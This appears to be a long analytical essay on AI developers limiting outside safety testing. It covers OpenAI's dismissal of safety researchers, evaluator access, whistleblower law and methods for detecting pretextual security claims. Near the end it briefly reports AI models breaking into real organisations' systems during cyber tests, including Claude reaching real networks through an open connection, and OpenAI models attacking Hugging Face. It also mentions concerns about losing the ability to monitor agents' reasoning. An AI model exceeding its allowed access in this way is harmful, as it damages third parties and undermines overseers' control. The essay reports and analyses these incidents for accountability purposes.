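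Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's newer, less monitorable model designs. They said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that Korbak had believed he was following the rules during an investigation for which OpenAI was still writing them.

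The letter's defence relies partly on the company's norms at the time. Norms are what colleagues and managers accept in practice, and they can be looser than the written policy, so Korbak and Balesni could have followed the norms and still broken a rule. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which suggests that the researchers thought the rules were unclear, although OpenAI called them "clear policies".

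OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the company gave no further details.

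All three researchers thought the stated reasons were false or incomplete, but their suspicions differed. Korbak believed OpenAI had dismissed him because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni, who called the dismissals "pretextual", believed the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang thought anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

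### What the two sides agree on

The two sides disagree about less than the accusations suggest. Both accept that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited the handling of information as its reason. They also agree that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the matter, since OpenAI said only that the misconduct went further than that. Wang acknowledges that she opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside auditors as promised, preserve monitorability, and keep up an open dialogue with outside safety researchers.

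They disagree about the following points, and most of the evidence that could settle them is inside OpenAI.

| Disputed point | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they broke the rules | They violated clear policies more than once | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time | The policies then in force and the messages they sent |
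| Whether the letter left something out | There was a further, significant breach of trust | The reasons OpenAI gave them do not add up | The findings of the internal investigation |
| Whether safety advocacy contributed | It played no part | It was the real reason | Messages between the people who decided, and OpenAI's treatment of others who broke the same rules |
| Whether staff are now afraid | Many researchers work productively with outside groups | Former colleagues fear speaking or working as they did before | Confidential interviews with current staff |

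METR is the one outside party that could check part of this, because it knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Even if METR published every message, readers would also need to know what OpenAI had authorised him to share.

The alleged further breach is the hardest claim to assess. If it happened and was serious, the researchers' accounts omit the most important fact. But the allegation is vague, which would make it hard to disprove if OpenAI had invented or exaggerated it. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not make clear whether it had ever told the three what the breach was, so they may be denying everything they know about while OpenAI is referring to something else.

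In OpenAI's reply, the research leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Opening the wrong email on a phone and reporting it at once is a good-faith mistake, so if Wang's account is accurate and complete, OpenAI did not follow its own standard. OpenAI must think that her account is wrong or that she did something else as well, and it has not said which.

### How strong the evidence of a pretext is

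The three researchers are good witnesses to what OpenAI told them but much weaker witnesses to why it dismissed them, because they were not present when it made the decision. Korbak himself reported as fact what he had been told about METR, while he introduced his warnings about monitoring with "I believe that was why I was fired". OpenAI's leaders know more about the decision, but they are accused of lying about it.

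Several details are consistent with a pretext. OpenAI removed three prominent safety advocates at once, all of whom had recently expressed alarm in public. It gave Korbak a reason too vague to answer and put nothing in writing. However, a cautious employer might also avoid written reasons after a real breach, and investigators looking into contacts with an outside group will naturally examine the people whose job was to talk to it.

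Other details suggest otherwise. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated his criticism until then. Its first public statement mentioned "accessing" information as well as handling it, which matches the reason Wang says she was given. The statement was vague, but it probably referred to something that had happened.

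OpenAI may well have had mixed motives. Managers may overlook a breach by someone they like and dismiss someone they find troublesome for the same breach. The violation would then be real, but the punishment would have depended on the advocacy. OpenAI could rebut this by showing that it had dismissed people who broke the same rules but had never criticised the company.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, it does not show that the company acted for security reasons, because "sensitive information" could mean trade secrets. Balesni understood the accusation to concern intellectual property. OpenAI did not claim in its statements that the three had made theft or misuse of a model more likely.

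### Whether OpenAI withdrew from METR

Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, and the letter asked the company not to use them as a reason to abandon outside auditors. Outsiders could test this prediction, unlike the claims about motive. In November OpenAI engaged METR as one of its four embedded assessors, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

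This counts against a full withdrawal. OpenAI had accused its own contact with METR of communicating improperly with the organisation, and could have used that as a reason to choose someone else. It could also have pointed to its three other assessors. On 9 October it had said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and its later conduct matched that statement.

The evidence is weaker because the three researchers had warned about a withdrawal in national news, so dropping METR would have seemed to prove them right. OpenAI had also agreed to independent assessments under the White House accord, and ITPro reported that OpenAI linked the November programme to that commitment. Under those pressures, a company might have kept METR on even if it would have preferred not to.

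The narrower scope isn't necessarily a partial withdrawal, because METR's proposal shows what METR wanted, not what it already had. The scope looks worse when compared with OpenAI's own promise. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-like access for outside assessors. In November, Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back", according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report.

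Balesni's testimony is the most useful on this point because he saw the negotiations himself and said when they happened. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised much more, and "nobody had a good answer". If he is right, even before the dismissals could serve as an excuse, OpenAI was offering less access than Altman had pledged.

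His account gives much less evidence of why OpenAI was doing this. Colleagues who had no good answer may not have known the reason or wanted to defend it. OpenAI told NPR in November that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said its arrangements balanced deep access against concerns including security and confidentiality. It is reasonable to start small with a new and untested arrangement, but that doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September, when standards were no further along.

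None of this settles why OpenAI dismissed the three. It could have punished them for their advocacy and kept METR because METR was useful or because dropping it would have looked bad. It could equally have dismissed them for a serious breach and then dropped METR over cost or scope. The November agreement is evidence about OpenAI's relations with METR, so it gives a reader who thought in October that the dismissals were retaliation little reason to change that view.

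The dismissals may also reduce what evaluators learn, even if OpenAI imposes no formal limit on access and doesn't want this result. Evaluators depend on employees to explain records and to mention problems nobody has asked about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". If employees believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they may answer only the exact questions they are asked.

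Apollo's terms make such caution more likely. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list. Under the publication terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an employee told Apollo why OpenAI had refused a request, Apollo might be unable to publish the reason, but it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

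### Biases on both sides

The three researchers have an obvious grievance, because they lost their jobs abruptly and OpenAI publicly accused them of misconduct. Anyone in that position would more readily believe in a bad motive than in a fair decision. They had also described the danger of AI in strong terms before they left. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. To someone who believes this, a delay in giving auditors access can look inexcusable even if its reason is ordinary.

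But the grievance doesn't explain everything they said. They were alarmed before the dismissals, so they didn't invent their concerns to get back at OpenAI. In the letter they praised the company's past openness and made requests so moderate that its leaders endorsed them. Wang's admission about the email is especially credible because it supports part of OpenAI's case.

Partial knowledge is a more serious problem with these accounts than dishonesty. Korbak could know everything about his own exchanges with METR without knowing what investigators found on a colleague's laptop. Each of the three can vouch for their own conduct, but they rely partly on trust when they vouch for one another. Their belief that all three dismissals had a single cause also goes beyond what OpenAI told them, because OpenAI gave Wang a different reason than it gave the other two.

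OpenAI's main source of bias is legal exposure, since dismissed employees can sue and regulators are also interested. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of having a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Admitting that it had dismissed researchers for their warnings would greatly help the state's case. OpenAI would therefore deny this whether or not it was true, so its denial has almost no value as evidence.

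The complaint calls for the same caution because it is one side's case, and the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief". According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The claim about OpenAI's culture is also too general to show why the company dismissed three particular people or limited any evaluator.

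OpenAI needs safety researchers to want to work there, so it would benefit from explaining the 2026 dismissals if it had a good explanation. But its experience with Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier OpenAI researcher, may have discouraged it from doing so. Aschenbrenner says that the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board, and that it told him explicitly which action led to his dismissal. Thezvi thinks that this made OpenAI look worse, and that the episode may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals.

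OpenAI explained its silence by saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. This normal policy is a good reason not to publish an investigator's findings, but a poor one for keeping them from the people concerned. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and a private letter would have exposed nobody. Legal caution is the likelier reason OpenAI withheld details from them.

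### Whistleblower protections

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. California has since dealt with part of this complaint through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

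As enacted, SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they can report a danger even if no law has been broken. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The Act also bars contracts that prevent these reports, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for making them anonymously.

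The protection depends on who receives the report. Employees may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. California's older and broader whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees generally when they report suspected violations of law to a government agency or a superior, but it doesn't list private evaluators either. Federal whistleblower laws mostly deal with particular subjects, such as securities fraud.

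These laws therefore cover few disputes about evaluator access. If an employee tells a manager that METR should have had three weeks instead of one, SB 53 protects the employee only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the short test creates a grave danger or breaks the Act. Most arguments about testing time would not meet that standard. But the Act also requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, so an employee could tell the attorney general that a developer had misreported this and be protected.

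Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI about losing the ability to monitor AI agents are closer to protected activity than anything he told METR. He would still have to persuade a court that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, and that he gave the warnings to someone the Act covers.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, California law requires the employer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A lawsuit under that rule could force OpenAI to produce policies, messages and investigation findings that nobody outside the company has seen. The October coverage mentions no such suit by the three researchers. The attorney general brought the November case under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, which does not require a court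 to decide why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

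## Tests for telling a security concern from a security pretext

Evaluators, reporters' sources and former employees have seldom seen a developer decide to limit testing, so readers usually have to infer the motive from what the developer did. A company worried about theft will tend to restrict different things, and at different times, than one worried about its launch date. The table lists what each motive would tend to lead a developer to do, though real companies will often depart from these patterns.

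| | Security | Commercial | Schedule | Government direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Limit starts when the developer finds a danger or builds a more dangerous model | Limit starts when there is something to keep from rivals, customers or investors | Limit tightens as the launch approaches | Limit starts soon after an order or request |
| Who else has access | Anyone who poses the same risk faces the same controls | Customers have the model; likely critics and people with ties to rivals do not | The developer's own testers are rushed too | Whoever the government allows |
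| Form of the limit | Covers the dangerous item, such as the weights or a helpful-only version | Covers what testers may learn or publish | Cuts the number of days | Follows the wording of the order |
| Safer access | Offered if it exists | Offered if it also protects the secret | Offered if it takes no extra time | Offered if the government agrees |
| End of the limit | When the danger passes or a precaution is ready | When the information loses its value, or never | After the launch | When the government withdraws its order |

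Some rows separate the motives better than others. Knowing when the limit ends is especially useful for identifying schedule pressure, since a developer that was only short of time can give testers another month once the model is on sale. A shortage of staff or computing power would look similar before the launch but might continue after it. An offer of safer access is less useful for separating security from commercial motives, because a locked room on the developer's premises helps protect both the model weights and trade secrets.

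### Testing the explanation

Seven tests can help a reader judge a security explanation. An honest company can fail any of them, so a failure makes a security motive less likely without ruling it out.

A developer that cites security should be able to name a specific threat, including who might do the harm and how. An outside specialist can check a specific claim, such as that someone who intercepts a model's activations could reconstruct part of the model, but not a general appeal to "security reasons". An honest developer may stay vague in public because naming a weakness would show attackers where to look, but it could still describe the threat privately to an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

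The explanation should also stay consistent. Suppose a company first cites theft of a model's weights, then switches to misuse when someone points out that the tester never receives them, and finally says it was worried about factual errors in the report. It appears to be looking for a reason nobody can rebut. However, the first spokesperson may have been guessing, or the company may have learned more about an incident and corrected itself. Narrowing the original claim is less suspicious than switching to a different danger.

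A precaution against a specific danger should end when the danger does, so the developer should be able to state a condition for lifting the limit, such as fixing a flaw or improving containment. Outsiders can then check the explanation later. OpenAI's claim that it lacked time to assemble fuller records of the Hugging Face attack could be checked this way, and it held up. A company that doesn't yet understand what went wrong may honestly have no condition to offer. It may also fear that stating one would force it to restore access just as another danger appears.

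### Testing the conduct

The remaining four tests depend less on what the developer says. The first is whether the developer treats comparable users equally. If thousands of customers can use a model under no tighter controls, a fear of misuse hardly explains why six researchers under a confidentiality agreement can't. But customers get the model with its safeguards, so a tester who wants a helpful-only version isn't comparable, because that version is more dangerous. OpenAI did well on this test in the Hugging Face investigation, when it locked its own researchers out of the main model too. A company with a real security concern might still fail because its contracts prevent it from cutting off customers at short notice, or because it monitors customers automatically and has no such system for testers.

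The limit should also fit the threat. Fear of theft, for instance, is a weak reason to shorten a black-box test. In an emergency, a developer can still impose a poorly fitting limit in good faith, because an engineer can switch off every outside account in minutes but may need weeks to work out which accounts were safe. That explanation becomes weaker the longer the limit lasts.

If a developer objects to outside testing only because of the security risk, it should welcome a safer arrangement, such as testing on its own premises. Refusing safer alternatives suggests that it objects to the testing itself. However, it may also refuse because it lacks the staff for the safer arrangement, or because its security team knows of a flaw that outsiders have overlooked.

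A security explanation is more believable when the developer gives something up because of it. A company that delays its own launch over the danger it cites to testers loses revenue, which few companies would accept to support a pretext. The explanation is less convincing when the limit requires no sacrifice and spares the company a critical report. Yet many sound precautions require no sacrifice either. For example, a developer is obviously right to refuse to email its weights to an evaluator, even though it loses nothing by refusing.

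Counting how many tests a developer fails would be misleading because the tests overlap. A company that keeps testers away from a model it sells freely will fail on equal treatment, and probably on fit, for the same reason.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a developer has cut a test short, and a reader thinks that exactly one motive was responsible. The reader gives security a probability of 0.4, commercial motives 0.3 and schedule 0.3. Bayes' rule, which also gives the weight of a developer's silence, extends to any number of motives Hᵢ and a new fact E:

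P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ)

The developer first says it acted for security reasons but gives no details. The reader then learns that many customers have the same model under no tighter controls.

| | Security | Commercial | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a vague security statement, given this motive | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the statement | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
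| Chance that customers have the same model, given this motive | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after learning about the customers | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the statement, the reader multiplies 0.4 by 0.8 to get 0.32 for security, and 0.3 by 0.6 to get 0.18 for each of the other two motives. The three products add up to 0.68, and 0.32 divided by 0.68 is 0.47. The probability of a security motive rises only from 0.4 to 0.47 because a company with another motive would often have said the same thing.

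The fact about customers matters much more, because it is five times as likely under either of the other motives as under security. The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. If the developer had screened its customers carefully, a reader might raise that figure to 0.3, and the probability of a security motive would then be 0.35 instead of 0.15. The calculation also assumes that the two facts are independent once the motive is known, but real pieces of evidence often aren't.

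There is good reason to doubt the security explanation, but neither fact favours a commercial motive over a schedule one. An offer of more time after the launch would favour the schedule motive, while a refusal to let the tester publish even after the launch would favour the commercial one.

### When more than one motive is true

The example assumes that the developer has only one motive, so evidence for one motive counts against the others. That assumption fails when a developer has mixed motives. Suppose the reader sees an internal message in which a sales manager asks to cut the test short to protect a trade secret. Using invented numbers again, the probability of such a message is 0.8 if the motive was commercial and 0.1 if it was either security or schedule. If the starting probabilities are again 0.4 for security and 0.3 for each of the other two, the message reduces the probability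 of security to 0.13.

But the sales manager's request doesn't rule out that the security team had concerns. The reader could split the 0.4 for security into 0.2 for security alone and 0.2 for security combined with a commercial motive. The request is as likely if both motives were present as if only the commercial one was.

| | Security alone | Security and commercial | Commercial alone | Schedule alone |
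|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of the message | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the message | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The probability that security contributed is still 0.40 after the message, while the probability that a commercial motive contributed has risen from 0.50 to 0.89. Evidence of a second motive is therefore weak evidence against the first unless there is reason to think the two exclude each other. But evidence that customers have the same model bears directly on whether the developer was worried about security at all.

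### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single decision from a few documents. One method for doing this is process tracing, in which the researcher looks for evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses about what caused an event. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests for such evidence, building on categories the political scientist Stephen Van Evera formulated in 1997. The tests differ in whether a hypothesis must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

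| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails | Example for an access limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It gains a little | It loses a little | The developer says "security" without details |
| Hoop | It stays in contention | It is out | For a theft motive: the item withheld could help a thief |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | It is somewhat weaker | For a schedule motive: a message from the decision-maker says a longer test would delay the launch |
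| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are out | It is out | A full record shows that the company considered every motive and acted on one |

A hoop test is mainly useful for ruling out explanations. For gpt-oss, fear of theft fails the test because OpenAI was about to publish the weights, but that doesn't rule out every other security motive. The motive being tested should be specific, such as "fear that a tester will steal the weights", because "security" covers so many dangers that it can pass almost any hoop test. Collier stresses the importance of specifying a hypothesis carefully before testing it against the evidence.

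Passing a smoking-gun test supports an explanation far more than failing it weakens the explanation. If an employee wrote in an internal message that testing was limited because of the launch date, the message would be very hard to explain unless the schedule had played a part. The lack of such a message is only weak evidence against a schedule motive, because companies rarely release their internal correspondence.

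In terms of probability, a true hypothesis will almost certainly pass its hoop test, so a failure counts heavily against it. Smoking-gun evidence would hardly ever turn up if the hypothesis were false. Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, and Mahoney points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind when the evidence is in considerable doubt. In the worked example, the fact about customers comes close to a failed hoop test for the security motive. If the reader were unsure whether customers had the same version of the model, it would be only a straw in the wind.

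Mixed motives complicate this method too. An article on process tracing in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* notes that a smoking gun affirms one hypothesis without excluding others. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. A message about the launch date could therefore establish a schedule motive without ruling out a security motive.

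### How courts treat a false explanation

American employment law has dealt for decades with employers whose stated reason for dismissing or rejecting someone may not be the real one. The Supreme Court set out the basic procedure for such cases in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, applied to return to the company after being laid off. The company rejected him, citing his part in illegal protests against it.

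Under the procedure, the employee first presents facts that suggest discrimination, for example that he was qualified and that the employer kept looking for someone with his qualifications. The employer must then state a legitimate reason, and the employee can try to show that this reason is a pretext. The Court thought a test of equal treatment would be especially relevant, namely whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious.

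In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved a halfway house's stated reasons for dismissing Melvin Hicks, but thought personal hostility might explain the dismissal better than race. The Supreme Court held that this disbelief did not automatically entitle Hicks to win. The UNC School of Government explains that an employer whose stated reason is false may still have had a legitimate reason it did not state.

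Seven years later, the Supreme Court's *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* clarified that a false explanation can still be strong evidence. A jury may infer that the employer is lying to cover up discrimination, partly because the employer is in the best position to give its actual reason. If the employee has already presented the basic facts, the jury may need no further proof of the motive. But the Supreme Court (2000) added that this evidence will not always be enough, because the rest of the record may make it irrational to conclude that the employer discriminated.

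A false security explanation is evidence that the developer is hiding something, but it doesn't prove this or show what is being hidden. The developer might be concealing a commercial calculation, an embarrassing shortage of engineers, or even a different security weakness it is afraid to disclose. Suspicion should increase if the developer learns that its first explanation was wrong and offers no other.

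Critics of an access limit often skip a step that employment law requires. Before arguing pretext, an employee must rule out some common innocent explanations, such as being unqualified. Critics would have a stronger case if they first showed that the evaluator was competent, requested access in good time and met the developer's security requirements.

The most useful case on mixed motives is *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board declined to renew teacher Fred Doyle's contract, citing both his call to a radio station about a dress code and his obscene gestures to students. The Constitution protected the call but not the gestures. The Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that the call was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could then defend itself by showing that it would probably have made the same decision anyway.

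The question for access is whether the developer would have imposed the same limit without its commercial motive. Suppose a company refuses white-box access because it fears both theft and competitors. If its security team would have insisted on the refusal anyway, the commercial motive was real but made no difference. If the security team would have accepted testing on the company's premises, but lawyers blocked it to protect trade secrets, the commercial motive decided the matter. Outsiders can sometimes look for a similar case in which one motive was absent. *Mt. Healthy* also places the burden of proof on the party with the records. That makes sense for developers too, since only they can show what their security staff advised at the time.

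The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in what Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) described as a fight over military use of the company's models. In the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found the government's conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software, because the department had kept pursuing a contract with the company immediately after taking action against it, and the government was still discussing collaboration on the model Mythos in sensitive contexts.

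The department's own records came close to proving pretext. In an earlier order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, Lin noted that in those records the department attributed the designation to the company's "hostile manner through the press". She also found that the broad measures did not appear to be directed at the stated security interests, which is a failure of fit.

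Lin's ruling settled only part of the dispute. According to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, the designation was made under two statutes, and in April an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic emergency relief in a parallel case. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) note in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that Lin's August judgment left one designation standing. The department said afterwards that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

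### Facebook and the New York University researchers

Facebook's treatment of a New York University research team is a close precedent, because the company cut off outside scrutiny and gave a protective reason. The team ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political ads on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that sent the team the ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled accounts belonging to members of the team. According to Fortune (2021), it also cut off their access to its archive of political ads.

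Facebook said it had acted to stop unauthorised scraping (automated copying of data) and to protect privacy "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". In that order, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had required Facebook to protect its users' privacy better. Facebook did describe a specific threat. Geek News Central's *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook's Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (2021) reports the company's claim that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and other information, some of it not publicly viewable.

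Two days after the account closures, Levine (2021), the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the agency's order had not required Facebook's actions. The company had by then acknowledged this. The order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine added that he hoped Facebook was not invoking privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

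Facebook changed its explanation in response to criticism. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the company clarified that the researchers had violated privacy terms it created in response to the FTC's order, not the order itself. This is a fairly mild failure of consistency. Facebook still cited privacy but could no longer claim that a regulator had left it no choice.

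Fit was a more serious problem. The researchers said the extension kept sending them data after Facebook closed their accounts, so the closures had apparently not stopped the collection that Facebook objected to. The researchers did lose access to the archive, which Facebook itself provided for research use. The company may have applied its usual penalty for scraping without considering what it would achieve in this case.

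Other evidence weakened the claim of harm. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had reviewed the extension before recommending it and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021) noted that independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of an ad, and asked Facebook for evidence that the extension had exposed anyone who had not consented.

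None of this proves that privacy was a pretext. Levine expressed a hope rather than a finding, and said that the agency does not resolve individual disputes of this kind. Facebook had paid a $5 billion settlement over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data gathered through an academic's app reached a political consultancy, so its lawyers had good reason to be nervous about researchers who collected data without permission. But the research could also embarrass the company by exposing how it handled political advertising. Mixed motives seem more likely than a pure pretext, and the inaccurate claim about the order is a reason to suspect that Facebook wanted its privacy case to look stronger than it was.

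### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

Seeing what a company withheld would not necessarily show outsiders why it limited testing, though they often assume it would. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) is a cautionary example. In that case, the Supreme Court first recognised the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would harm national security.

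In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the aircraft had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. It offered instead to let the three surviving crew members testify about anything that was not classified, but it would not let even the trial judge read the report in private. The judge therefore ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision without looking at the report, and the widows settled for 75 percent of their original award.

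In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found that the report had become public. She expected military secrets but saw none. Fisher (2008), in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, told a Senate committee that the report contained nothing about the secret equipment, and that newspapers had revealed the day after the crash that the plane was carrying such equipment. He thought the Air Force could have removed any sensitive details and released the rest.

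The families sued again, claiming that the government had deceived the Supreme Court, and lost. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, wrote for the appeals court that the Air Force had objected to disclosing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" meant the plane, the claim could cover ordinary technical details about a B-29, which the report contained. He also noted that the report named the squadron and the required altitude, and that a judge fifty years later could hardly know what a Soviet spy would have found useful.

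Fisher replied that the newspapers had already reported the altitude, and that everyone knows bombers can drop bombs. He has the better argument about whether the Air Force needed to withhold the whole report. But the families had to meet the demanding standard of clear evidence of intentional fraud, and they failed because the officials' words could reasonably be read as true. Aldisert did not have to decide whether the Air Force acted in 1949 and 1950 out of fear of spies or to hide its own negligence.

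The claim was worded so broadly that it could not be disproved even after the report became public. A developer's claim that a redaction is for "security" or "confidentiality" is hard to disprove for the same reason. Reading the removed text is still worthwhile, because it may contain nothing dangerous on any interpretation. This check works best when someone qualified reads the text soon after the decision, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions, and can ask what the company was worried about.

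Later testimony from the person who made the claim can reveal more than the document. In 1971 the government's chief advocate, Erwin Griswold, warned the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would gravely endanger the country. In a 1989 newspaper article that Fisher quotes, Griswold conceded that he knew of no sign the leak had endangered the country. He added that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment. His admission is much stronger evidence of exaggeration than anything in the *Reynolds* file, but it came eighteen years after his warning.

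### Dismissing a real threat because it suits the company

Nearly every sound security precaution also benefits the developer, so readers who know these cases can make the opposite mistake and reject a real security concern because of that benefit. For example, a frontier model's weights are dangerous in the wrong hands and are also among the company's most valuable property, so protecting them serves both purposes. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 90 percent of limits with a security motive benefit the company, as do all limits with a commercial motive. Learning that a limit benefits the company then changes the odds only slightly, from 4 to 3 in favour of security to 3.6 to 3. Anthropic's halt of outside cyber tests and the exclusion of UK AISI from Mythos 5.1 could each have had a good security reason even if they were convenient for someone.

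Outsiders may also underestimate a danger because the information looks harmless. Log-probabilities, for example, reveal something of a model's structure. Aldisert similarly pointed out that intelligence services can assemble small details into something valuable.

Even information that is already public can be sensitive if an insider confirms it. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo prisoner sought testimony from two former CIA contractors about a detention site that many public sources placed in Poland. The Supreme Court accepted that their confirmation could damage the CIA's relations with foreign intelligence services, which rely on its discretion. A developer might similarly refuse to confirm a leaked flaw in its safeguards, because attackers may not know whether the leak is genuine.

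The justices disagreed about the government's motive in that case. Law & Crime's *Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor Dissent Together as SCOTUS Allows CIA 'Black Sites'* reports that Neil Gorsuch thought the government wanted to impede a Polish investigation and avoid embarrassment, and that he cited *Reynolds* as a reason not to take such claims at face value. The majority relied on the rule from *Reynolds* that the more a party needs the information, the harder a judge should probe the claim of secrecy. Applied outside court, this rule means a developer owes a fuller explanation for refusing something an evaluator cannot work without than for refusing something merely convenient.

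The harm a wrong judgment could do matters as well as its probability. In the first worked example, the probability that security was the motive ended at 0.15, about one in seven. That is low enough to doubt the developer's explanation, but far too high to justify publishing a way around its safeguards as if the danger were invented. An evaluator can instead propose a form of access that would be safe even if the concern were real, such as a test on the developer's premises with staff the developer has screened. If the developer accepts, testing can go ahead without settling the motive. If it refuses, it should be able to tell the evaluator which danger remains.

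## Anthropic's halt of outside cyber tests and the UK institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1

Anthropic limited outside testing twice in the summer of 2026. On 23 July it stopped evaluators from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and it later explained why at length. On 1 September it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting UK AISI test it, and gave almost no explanation.

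### What Anthropic stopped in July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. All three involved tests built by Irregular, an outside security firm. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

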